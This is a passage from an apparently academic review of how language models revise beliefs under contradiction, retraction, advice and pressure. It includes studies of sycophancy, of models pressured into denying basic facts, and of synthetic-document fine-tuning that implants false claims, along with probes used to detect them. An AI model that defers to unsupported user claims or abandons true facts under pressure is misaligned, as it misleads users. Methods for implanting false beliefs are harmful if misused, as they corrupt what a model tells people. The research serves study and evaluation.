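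The influence of wording supports this reading. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the document less often when the prompt invited reasonable judgment than when it demanded strict adherence. Sun and colleagues found that forceful wording ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use") raised the average score of Mistral-7B from 46% to 49% but lowered that of OLMo2-7B from 45% to 31%. It seems unlikely that stronger wording changed either model's beliefs about missiles or villages.

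Asking the model to answer from memory is a better test, because a model that still repeats the passage does so against instructions. Even then, the passage may only have distracted the model by making one of the options more probable. Sun and colleagues also tested claims that hardly anything else depends on, such as what most people in one village do for a living, so these experiments are about changed facts rather than conceptual change. They also couldn't have detected a synthetic model like the children's hollow earth, because none of the answer options combined the two explanations of the grooves.

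To detect accommodation, researchers would have to test whether a model applies a claim to other questions. For instance, a model that has accommodated the claim that Mars's gravity made the grooves on Phobos should draw new conclusions about Deimos, the planet's other moon. The tasks in Luo and colleagues partly test this, since a model that writes the wrong procedure into a trauma protocol is using the claim rather than just picking it from a list. But the model does so within a single conversation and at the user's request.

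Luo and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the reasoning written beforehand, which chat programs often hide. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict between the document and their prior knowledge considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. Claude mentioned it more often in its explanations. Someone who read only Gemini's explanations would have underestimated how often it detected the conflict.

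## Experiments that withdraw evidence or apply pressure in conversation

Suppose a detective suspects the gardener because a witness saw him near the house and his fingerprints are on the safe. If the witness withdraws her statement, the detective should still suspect the gardener because of the fingerprints. But if her statement had been the only evidence, the detective should drop the suspicion. Logicians call removing a belief contraction, and it has to handle both cases. Any test of whether a language model revises rationally must also cover both, because a researcher who tests only one can't tell a model that reconsiders the evidence from one that always gives way or always repeats itself.

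### An early benchmark

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne studied how an extra premise can make people withdraw a conclusion. Her participants read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has one to finish. They concluded that she would study late. When they also read that she will study late if the library stays open, many no longer drew that conclusion, because the library might close. When the extra premise was instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, they still drew it.

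*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turned this task into Belief-R, a benchmark for language models. It has 1,074 questions in which the extra premise should change the conclusion and 670 in which it shouldn't. Five human annotators judged each question, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

The study tested about 30 models. Most of the smaller ones that could draw the original conclusion almost never withdrew it. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, withdrew it more often, but models that did well on questions where the conclusion should be withdrawn tended to do badly on questions where it should be kept, or the reverse. The best models averaged about 50% accuracy across the two kinds of question. A program that ignored every extra premise would get the same score, with 100% on the questions where the conclusion should be kept and 0%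 on the others. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly helped.

Low scores on Belief-R don't necessarily mean bad reasoning, because the correct answers come from people's judgments rather than from logic. The task is to say what must follow if the premises are true. In standard logic, it still follows that the woman will study late, whatever the third premise adds, so Belief-R marks a valid inference as wrong. Belief-R also adds premises but never withdraws one.

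### Withdrawing one of two reasons

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) withdrew the premises themselves. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the other version, the candidate with priority does not have the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

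Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights answered the first question almost perfectly. After the withdrawal, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. The researchers also adapted three existing collections of questions. In bAbI, a model works out where someone is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from others. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with and without a brief written reason before the answer:

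| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The 93.1% makes the models look better than they are, because a model that simply crossed out B and picked the best remaining option would be right whenever the answer should change. It would also be wrong whenever the answer should stay. OLMo-3-7B came close to this, scoring 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay. The 46.7% doesn't describe a typical model either, since five models scored below 30% and the other five above 60%. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, kept the right answer in 97.8% of cases.

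The written reasons suggest one source of the errors. In one example, candidate S had 837 points and X had 774. After S lost priority, two Gemma models chose X and explained that X had the highest score. They had apparently treated the loss of priority as disqualifying S. Writing a reason still helped on average, and it barely reduced accuracy in the cases where the answer should change.

The logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models often got the original question wrong. When the answer to one of these questions should change, it always changes to "unknown", so a model that tended to answer "unknown" after any withdrawal would score well on those cases. This may be why accuracy on FOLIO rose from 63.1% to 81.3%. On bAbI, the models that gave no reasons did slightly worse when the answer should change, so they don't generally tend to abandon their answers.

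Park and colleagues then tried to correct the problem in five of the models with instructions. Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence, and to change their answer only if that evidence required it, raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points. On the candidate task, the gains were 8.6 points with the specific instructions and 7.0 with the general advice, so the general advice worked nearly as well there.

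Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on the candidate task, all five models kept the right answer in at least 98.8% of cases. Training on each of the other three tasks raised accuracy on that same task by 32 to 53 points in cases where the answer should stay. But training on the candidate task raised this accuracy by only 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse at FOLIO. The skill should have carried over better if the models had learned to check which reasons remain after a withdrawal, so they may mostly have learned to compare three scores.

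The models often abandoned a conclusion that they still had good reason to keep, whereas people in studies of continued influence go on reasoning from the paint in the closet after learning that the closet was empty. However, people rely on the paint less if they have another explanation, and the candidate task always provides a replacement, because the scores determine the choice when no candidate has priority. The models also had to answer the same question twice, and repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. People might also change their answers for that reason, but Park and his co-authors didn't test any people.

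### First answers and contrary advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of a model's first answer from the effect of new information. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they told the model what another language model had chosen and how often that adviser was right, then asked for a final answer. They invented the adviser, so they could vary its advice and stated accuracy. They also either left the first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx", a way of removing an earlier answer that isn't possible with people.

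Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 39.2% and 85.0% of cases, respectively. The difference between the visible and hidden conditions disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. When the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answers to a very easy question with wrong ones, it changed most of them, so it was not just copying the visible answer. People also become more attached to an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

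The same model, Gemma, gave contrary advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it 37% sure, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by about the right amount.

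If an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees with a model, the model should keep any answer it is more than 60% sure of. But Gemma usually switched unless it was at least 92% sure. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, Gemma switched unless it was at least 77% sure. Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement, whereas people with confirmation bias give too much weight to information that agrees with them. GPT-4o showed both this oversensitivity to disagreement and the attachment to its first answer.

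These results make it risky to call a model stubborn or easily led based on one experiment. Whether a model keeps its previous answer can depend as much on whether that answer is still in the context as on the evidence. But the models in the candidate task often dropped their first answers even though those were still in the context.

### Is it revision or sycophancy?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along too readily with what the user seems to believe or want. Researchers often attribute it to training that rewards answers people like. A model that changes its answer only to match what the user seems to want is more like a pupil who writes what the teacher wants to read than one who has revised a concept.

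Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy alone doesn't explain their results. They would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and sycophancy wouldn't explain why a model sticks to its own answer when that answer is visible to it. They still think training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential to advice in general.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the idea more directly on two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party.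 When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If the models deferred only to please the user, they should have deferred less when the user would not see the answer, but the difference was small. The researchers checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer. They conclude that models are sycophantic about facts partly because a useful process goes wrong, in which models revise their answers using information in the context but give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims.

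If they are right, a model that resists users may also resist good evidence. In a further test, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the claimed answer in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic when only the user's claims are counted, but it distinguished less between the user and the reliable source, with a gap of 6 points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

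Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, but that can't explain what happened within a single model. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off with several methods of reducing sycophancy, even when they tried to improve both behaviours at once.

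In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers, and set those weights to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers selected weights using examples with reliable sources instead, about a third were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

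### Pressure on core beliefs

The experiments described so far at least gave the models a claim about the question. Sokol and colleagues instead pressured models without offering evidence against the particular fact at issue. They tried to get each model to give up five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

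The messages applied four kinds of pressure. Some questioned whether a model that has learned everything from text can know anything. Others appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing instead of answering its arguments.

All the models rejected the false claims at first, but the researchers eventually got every one to accept them. The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to persuade them. Some of the February models rejected such appeals, pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create, and kept to the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way to sceptical arguments about knowledge, though the most resistant did so only after the user also attacked their style of arguing.

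"Giving way" covers two outcomes, because Sokol and her co-authors counted a model as failing if it either asserted the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment. Suspending judgment is a much smaller change. For example, a philosophy student who can't answer a sceptic may suspend judgment about arithmetic during a seminar and still use it to check her bill at lunch.

The design also finds ways that models can fail but doesn't measure how often they do. A model counted as failing if it gave way in even one of five runs. If it gave way in one run out of ten on average, and the runs were independent, it would still have a 41% chance of failing at least once in five. The later models resisted some kinds of pressure better, but the study can't show how much less often they would fail in ordinary use. It is also hard to compare how long they resisted, because the methods section describes conversations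 that stopped when the model gave way, while a figure caption describes conversations that always ran for 20 turns.

Sokol and her co-authors expect people to concede an argument while keeping their belief, and they note that no model did this at the point where it gave way. But that is true by definition, since a model that kept its belief would not have given way. More seriously, they didn't apply the same pressure to unimportant facts. A model could protect its central beliefs better than its peripheral ones and still give up both under enough pressure.

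### Choosing between a general fact and a special circumstance

Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, compared central claims with peripheral ones. They paired 1,709 general scientific facts with observations that seemed to contradict them. For example, young amphibians live in water, but someone reports seeing one on land. In one task, the model had to decide whether the better explanation was that young amphibians do not live in water or that something unusual, such as a food shortage, had driven this one onto land. GPT-4 chose the special circumstance in 79.5% of cases. This choice protects the general fact, much as the astronomers protected Newton's theory by proposing Neptune.

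A second task asked whether, in view of the observation, the model would revise the general fact or a statement that there was no special circumstance. GPT-4 protected the fact by revising the other statement in only 15.6% of cases. When it had to write its own conclusion, it mentioned a special circumstance or otherwise avoided fully rejecting the fact in 32.5% of cases. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models protect central knowledge in some tasks and not in others.

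Neither of the first two results is strong evidence about central beliefs. "Young amphibians do not live in water" is a poor explanation of one animal on land, so a model could reject it without protecting a central belief. In the second task, the observation openly contradicts the general fact, while the other statement denies something nobody has mentioned. Many of the facts are also not central in Sokol's sense. For example, if some cardboard turned out to be magnetic, hardly any other beliefs would have to change.

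Ten people also took part, five in each task. All five who chose explanations usually preferred the special circumstance, as GPT-4 did. In the revision task, three of the five usually kept the general fact, and the other two still kept it more often than GPT-4 did. With so few people, this only hints at a difference between people and GPT-4. In the experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues, most people changed or dropped an everyday rule when it was contradicted, so GPT-4's readiness to revise the general claim may not be very different from people's.

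## Experiments that train a contradicting claim into a model

Fine-tuning a model on a false claim changes its weights, which can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. These experiments therefore have to measure both whether the model adopts the claim and what happens to the rest of its knowledge.

### What a training step does

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way as the original training. For each word in the training text, it lowers a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that word based on the text before it. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each word in its vocabulary, and training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose that after "The capital of Spain is", a model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.95 and "Barcelona" 0.001. Training on the false sentence pushes the score for "Barcelona" up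 with a strength of 0.999, about twenty times the 0.05 for "Madrid" when training on the true one.

This step doesn't check whether Barcelona could be the capital. Developers may filter the text beforehand, but once a sentence is in the training data, the less the model expected it, the more strongly training pushes the model toward it. This is almost the reverse of Rescher's rule that the more plausible claim should be kept. A model's earlier knowledge still slows learning, because an improbable word's probability has further to rise, but the model doesn't use that knowledge to judge the claim before learning it.

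### Contradictions in single sentences

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) call this "indiscriminate learning". They first examined whether a model contains the information needed for a check. They used three kinds of short factual sentence. A familiar fact is one the model knows, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French. A dissonant fact contradicts a familiar one, for instance by naming another language. A novel fact is about something the model has never encountered, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", which another model invented.

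For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activity inside GPT-2 small and the changes that training on the sentence would have made. A simple classifier given summaries of these numbers identified the kind of sentence correctly in 94.7% of cases, and in 99.5% after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the familiar facts. Using only the probabilities in the original model's output gave 98.3%.

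The invented facts made the task easier, since a classifier might recognise names like "Floating Academia of Zephyria" just because they are odd. But a classifier that only spotted odd names, and guessed between familiar and dissonant facts, would be right about two thirds of the time. The model's internal activity therefore does differ when a sentence contradicts what the model has learned, though standard training doesn't use this difference.

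The researchers then trained GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts that stood for its old knowledge. When they trained it on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing, it still got about 93% of the old ones right. In another condition, it learned the old and new facts and then a set of sentences contradicting the new ones. The old facts were unrelated to these contradictions, but the model lost most of them:

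| Contradictions | Learned | Learned when reworded | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 58% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 43% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 44% | 18% |

Clemente and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing only neurons that earlier training had hardly used. This let the model learn new facts while keeping more than 98% of the old ones, but it did not work for contradictions. When they changed 8,000 such neurons to teach ten contradictions, the model kept 91% of the old facts but learned only 2% of the contradictions. When they changed 20,000 to teach a thousand contradictions, the model learned nearly all of them but kept only 8% of the old facts.

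Oddly, ten contradictions did more damage than a thousand. Part of the harm may have come from training repeatedly on so few sentences, and the researchers did not test ten new facts that contradicted nothing. Contradictions also took twice as many passes to learn as new facts did. However, the researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with the same settings for both kinds of fact. Contradictions still did much more damage, even though the model learned them less well. So contradiction itself seems to contribute to the damage, at least in these models.

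The models were small and old. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has about 124 million weights. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), but neither is close to a current model. Clemente and colleagues suggest that their results point to "fundamental limitations in how neural networks handle contradictions". That is a broad conclusion to draw from three early models and a collection of one-sentence facts.

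### How one surprising text spreads

Training on a text can disturb a model's unrelated answers even when the text contradicts nothing in particular. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on a strange passage about hurricanes that ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. (A different Sun led the experiments on the grooves of Phobos.) A model trained this way also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion".

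The researchers repeated this with 1,320 texts, ranging from plain true statements to random words, in a separate training run for each. Every text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan" or "electrician". They measured the spread, which they call priming, as the average of

P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. The ratio can be large even if the word stays rare. If the probability of "vermilion" sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the ratio is 1,000, but the model will still usually name another colour.

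The probability a model gave the keyword in its text before training predicted how far the keyword would spread afterwards. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 caused priming, while those above it caused very little. This pattern held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text, spaced among ordinary training examples, were enough to produce it. The relation was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt.

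The strength of a single training update can't explain the threshold, because 1 − p is already 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, for a word with a probability of 1 in 100. Perhaps a surprising word spreads because the model has to change more in total to memorise it. Memorising and spreading rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

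The researchers found two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite a text with intermediate ideas that make the keyword less surprising when it appears. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced it by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some of that drop might have happened anyway because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but simply rewording the texts reduced priming less. The second way was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes, which reduced priming by a median of 96% in PaLM-2. Apparently, the changes that contributed most to priming were not needed for learning the text.

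### Forty thousand documents about one false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning surrounds a claim with much more supporting text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. A language model then planned and wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and revised them to be more consistent. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, which has over 500 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. The invented text came to some 20 million word fragments, about 500 per document, and cost around $80 per claim.

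They compared this method with two others. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive standing instructions and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the weights that link a subject to one of its properties, for example to change the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. They tested 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. The table gives an example of each and the results of training on documents:

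| Class | Example | Used in practical tasks | Survived critique | Missed by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | All |
| Before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually | None |
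| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often | Often not | None |

The results for the first class are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government, and made up versions in which these didn't happen. The original model already favoured the false versions in many cases. The scores also leave out cases where a model declined to answer, which were about half for the original model and a fifth for the trained one.

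To measure belief depth, Slocum and colleagues tested generality, robustness and internal representation. They tested generality with tasks that never mentioned the claim itself. For example, a model that had learned the false cake temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false claims widely in these tasks, but directly edited models mostly did not.

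Prompting and training produced different results in the robustness tests. One false claim was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

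Trained models also usually kept their claims through a four-turn debate with Claude. The published debate about Kansas is not a hard test, though. Claude argued mainly that so narrow a majority could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, which doesn't contradict the implanted claim, and it never mentioned the real result. When the researchers pointed out facts that did conflict with an implanted claim, the models still tended to keep it, often with a vague reply that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. People protect theories in a similar way, but a good auxiliary hypothesis specifies what else must be true, which these vague replies did not.

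Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false claims either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that its training may never have rewarded it for questioning its own beliefs.

For the internal tests, they trained probes, simple classifiers meant to separate true from false statements using a model's internal activity. A probe trained on general knowledge classed most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, both after prompting and after training. A stricter probe had a better chance of finding a difference between implanted truths and falsehoods because it was trained on labelled examples of both. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true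 claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probe on all of them except those on the topic used for testing. It identified every subtle and egregious falsehood. The model did not necessarily disbelieve them, though. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

Plausibility clearly affects what training can implant, although no step of training evaluates it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well how successfully training implanted the claim (r² near 0.6 on most tests). The model's stated 1-to-10 rating of a claim's plausibility was a weak predictor. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between how plausible models rated a document and how they treated it. Implausible claims also needed more varied text. Belief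 usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used only 2,000 different documents, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

### Gravity by the cube

Under Newton's law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the pull between them to a quarter, whereas an inverse-cube law would reduce it to an eighth. A model trained on documents about the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, and even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false.

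This looks like the coexistence of old and new ideas in adults, but deliberate thought seems to have the opposite effect in the model. Adults are more likely to fall back on the old idea when they answer in a hurry, and with time they give the one they learned later. The model gave the later idea by default, and scrutiny brought back the earlier one. In both cases scrutiny favours the correct idea, which probably has the most other knowledge supporting it.

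The wording of the request may also have helped. In a published example of this test, the researchers told the model that the text came from a model with false beliefs and asked what precisely was false. Any reader asked to find an error in a passage about cubic gravity will suspect the cubic law. Making the same request about a correct passage would show how readily the model labels true claims as false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content and not on how the model acquired it.

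The cubic law is also one of the few claims here that come close to conceptual change, because much of physics would have to change with it, whereas almost nothing depends on a golfer's contract. The egregious claims may therefore have been fragile because they were implausible, because they were central, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test claims that are absurd but isolated, and others that are believable but would force many revisions.

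### Warnings and sources that training ignores

If models judged plausibility during training, a clear warning should reduce what they learn. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. Another version also specified which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false, so it could make this judgment but did not apply it while learning.

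The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference either. Replacing them with real, well-known ones or removing them left belief about the same, and only a change from technical to everyday language lowered it somewhat. Sources matter much more in the prompt, where a false account had the most influence when it seemed to come from a web search. A true account from the same kind of search could undo much of what training had implanted. Rescher's emphasis on sources thus fits how models use text in the prompt much better than how they learn from training documents.

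One instruction did prevent the model from learning the claim. When the training examples were conversations in which a standing instruction told the model to pretend that the claim was true, the model no longer asserted the claim once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers, though nobody has traced the changes in the weights to check. If they are right, the model is a little like a student who learns the answers for school science and uses them only at school.

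### The same claim in the prompt and in the weights

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) more directly compared putting a false claim in the prompt with training a model on documents that state it, mainly using Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on the documents stated the claim as their own knowledge.

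They also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through the computation into the words associated with it, and counted how often words like "false" or "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim in its prompt. In a model trained on documents about that claim, the words were rare for that claim but still common for false claims it had not been trained on.

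This partly conflicts with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose general-knowledge probes classed prompted falsehoods as true. But Slocum's group used a larger model and the most persuasive of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger put a single claim between tags. A probe that separates true from false quiz answers may also respond to what a model is about to assert, whereas the lens is used to detect signs of doubt. The behavioural evidence is less ambiguous, because both studies found that models abandoned claims more easily under pressure when the claims came only from the prompt.

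Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on thousands of claims so that it would treat any claim between the tags as true. It cited the prompt less and showed few internal signs of doubt, but it still gave in to a sceptical user more often than models trained on the specific claim. Egregious claims were still among the hardest to instil.

### Why the damage differed

GPT-2 small lost most of its old facts after training on ten contradictions, whereas Llama could still write programs and make estimates after training on 40,000 documents that contradicted its existing knowledge. Part of the difference is that Clemente's group tested 2,000 old facts, while Slocum's group mostly tested the implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger provide better evidence that broader knowledge survives. The models they trained on documents scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of knowledge, science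 and mathematics, but became somewhat worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, was heavily damaged, while Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion, did well on the standard tests. The old facts may have differed more than the models' sizes did. GPT-2's old facts were sentences it had just memorised, while the standard tests cover knowledge that appeared in many forms during a model's long training.

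The training text probably matters too. If a model has to learn only that the capital of Spain is Barcelona, it can do so through a crude change that makes "Barcelona" more likely in many contexts, because nothing in the training text penalises that change. With a varied set of documents, the model has to predict the right words in many different settings, and training on ordinary web pages as well penalises changes that disrupt its other predictions. The documents can also settle questions that a bare contradiction leaves open, such as whether the length of the year changes under cubic gravity.

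Several results support this explanation. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less to related ones. Without the web pages, models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS could mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Adding the pages made this less common, as did starting every synthetic document with a tag that the model was not trained to produce. Sun and colleagues' stepping stones reduced spillover by making the text itself less abrupt.

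However, mixing in ordinary text is not enough by itself to protect unrelated facts. The passage about vermilion was only one of eight examples in each batch, and the model still applied the colour to sand and skin. Nobody has yet trained one modern model on the same contradictions as single sentences and as varied documents, each with and without ordinary text, and counted the unrelated facts it loses in each case. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection comes from the coherence of the documents and how much from the ordinary text mixed in with them.

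## Studies that compare people and models on the same material

In the retraction experiments, models compared candidates' scores and people read about a warehouse fire, so they may have responded differently because the material was different. To test directly whether theories of human revision apply to models, researchers have to give people and models the same claims, contradicting information and questions.

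### What a comparison can match

The simplest studies compare group averages to check whether people and models change their answers by the same amount overall. Researchers can also compare how people and models react to each argument, or pair each person with a model that has been given that person's details.

A model can match people's average answer without matching how individuals respond. Suppose that after reading an article, ten people become surer of a claim and ten become less sure by the same amount. The average change is zero, which a model that never changes its answers would match exactly. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that used models in place of human respondents and found that 35 had checked only average answers. In each of four data sets, a crude rule that gave everyone the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than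 models that had a description of each person.

Realistic answers are also poor evidence that a model can predict change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models predicted individuals' answers nearly as well as ordinary regression, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100 compared with 23 to 24. But their estimates of how much the experiment's messages changed those answers were about twice as far off.

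### Reading the same Reddit comments

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared models with individual people. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant. Each model was given the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, plus the same comments, and had to produce the second rating and the ranking.

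For five of the six models, the second ratings were not significantly too high or too low on average. This test is easy to pass because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini came closest to the human average but was off by 0.82 points for the typical participant, the second-largest error of the six. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest error, at 0.64 points. A program that repeated each person's first rating might also have done well, since people often kept theirs, but the main results don't include that baseline.

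The models shared three biases. They generally chose neutral positions too often and extreme ones too rarely. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Finally, they failed to predict which comments a person would find convincing. The correlation between a model's ranking of the comments and the person's was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

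The ranking result partly reflects disagreement among participants, which was so great that most comments had an average rank near the middle. To predict someone's ranking, a model would have needed to know that person's taste, and age or personality scores may reveal little about that. The models also tended to prefer the same comments whichever participant they were playing, so they seem to have judged the comments without much regard for the reader.

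The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. When Gemini played people who had seen a statement in favour of basic income, their simulated support fell by 0.54 points, compared with only 0.05 for those who had seen the opposite statement. The actual participants' support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively. When the models also had to guess the first rating, all six produced unrealistic first and second ratings. Simulations of social media debates often run for many rounds, so a model's errors in one round become its starting point for the next.

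### Predicting which reply changed a mind

The Reddit comments came from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these marks to collect 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair contained two replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately, deciding whether it had changed their view.

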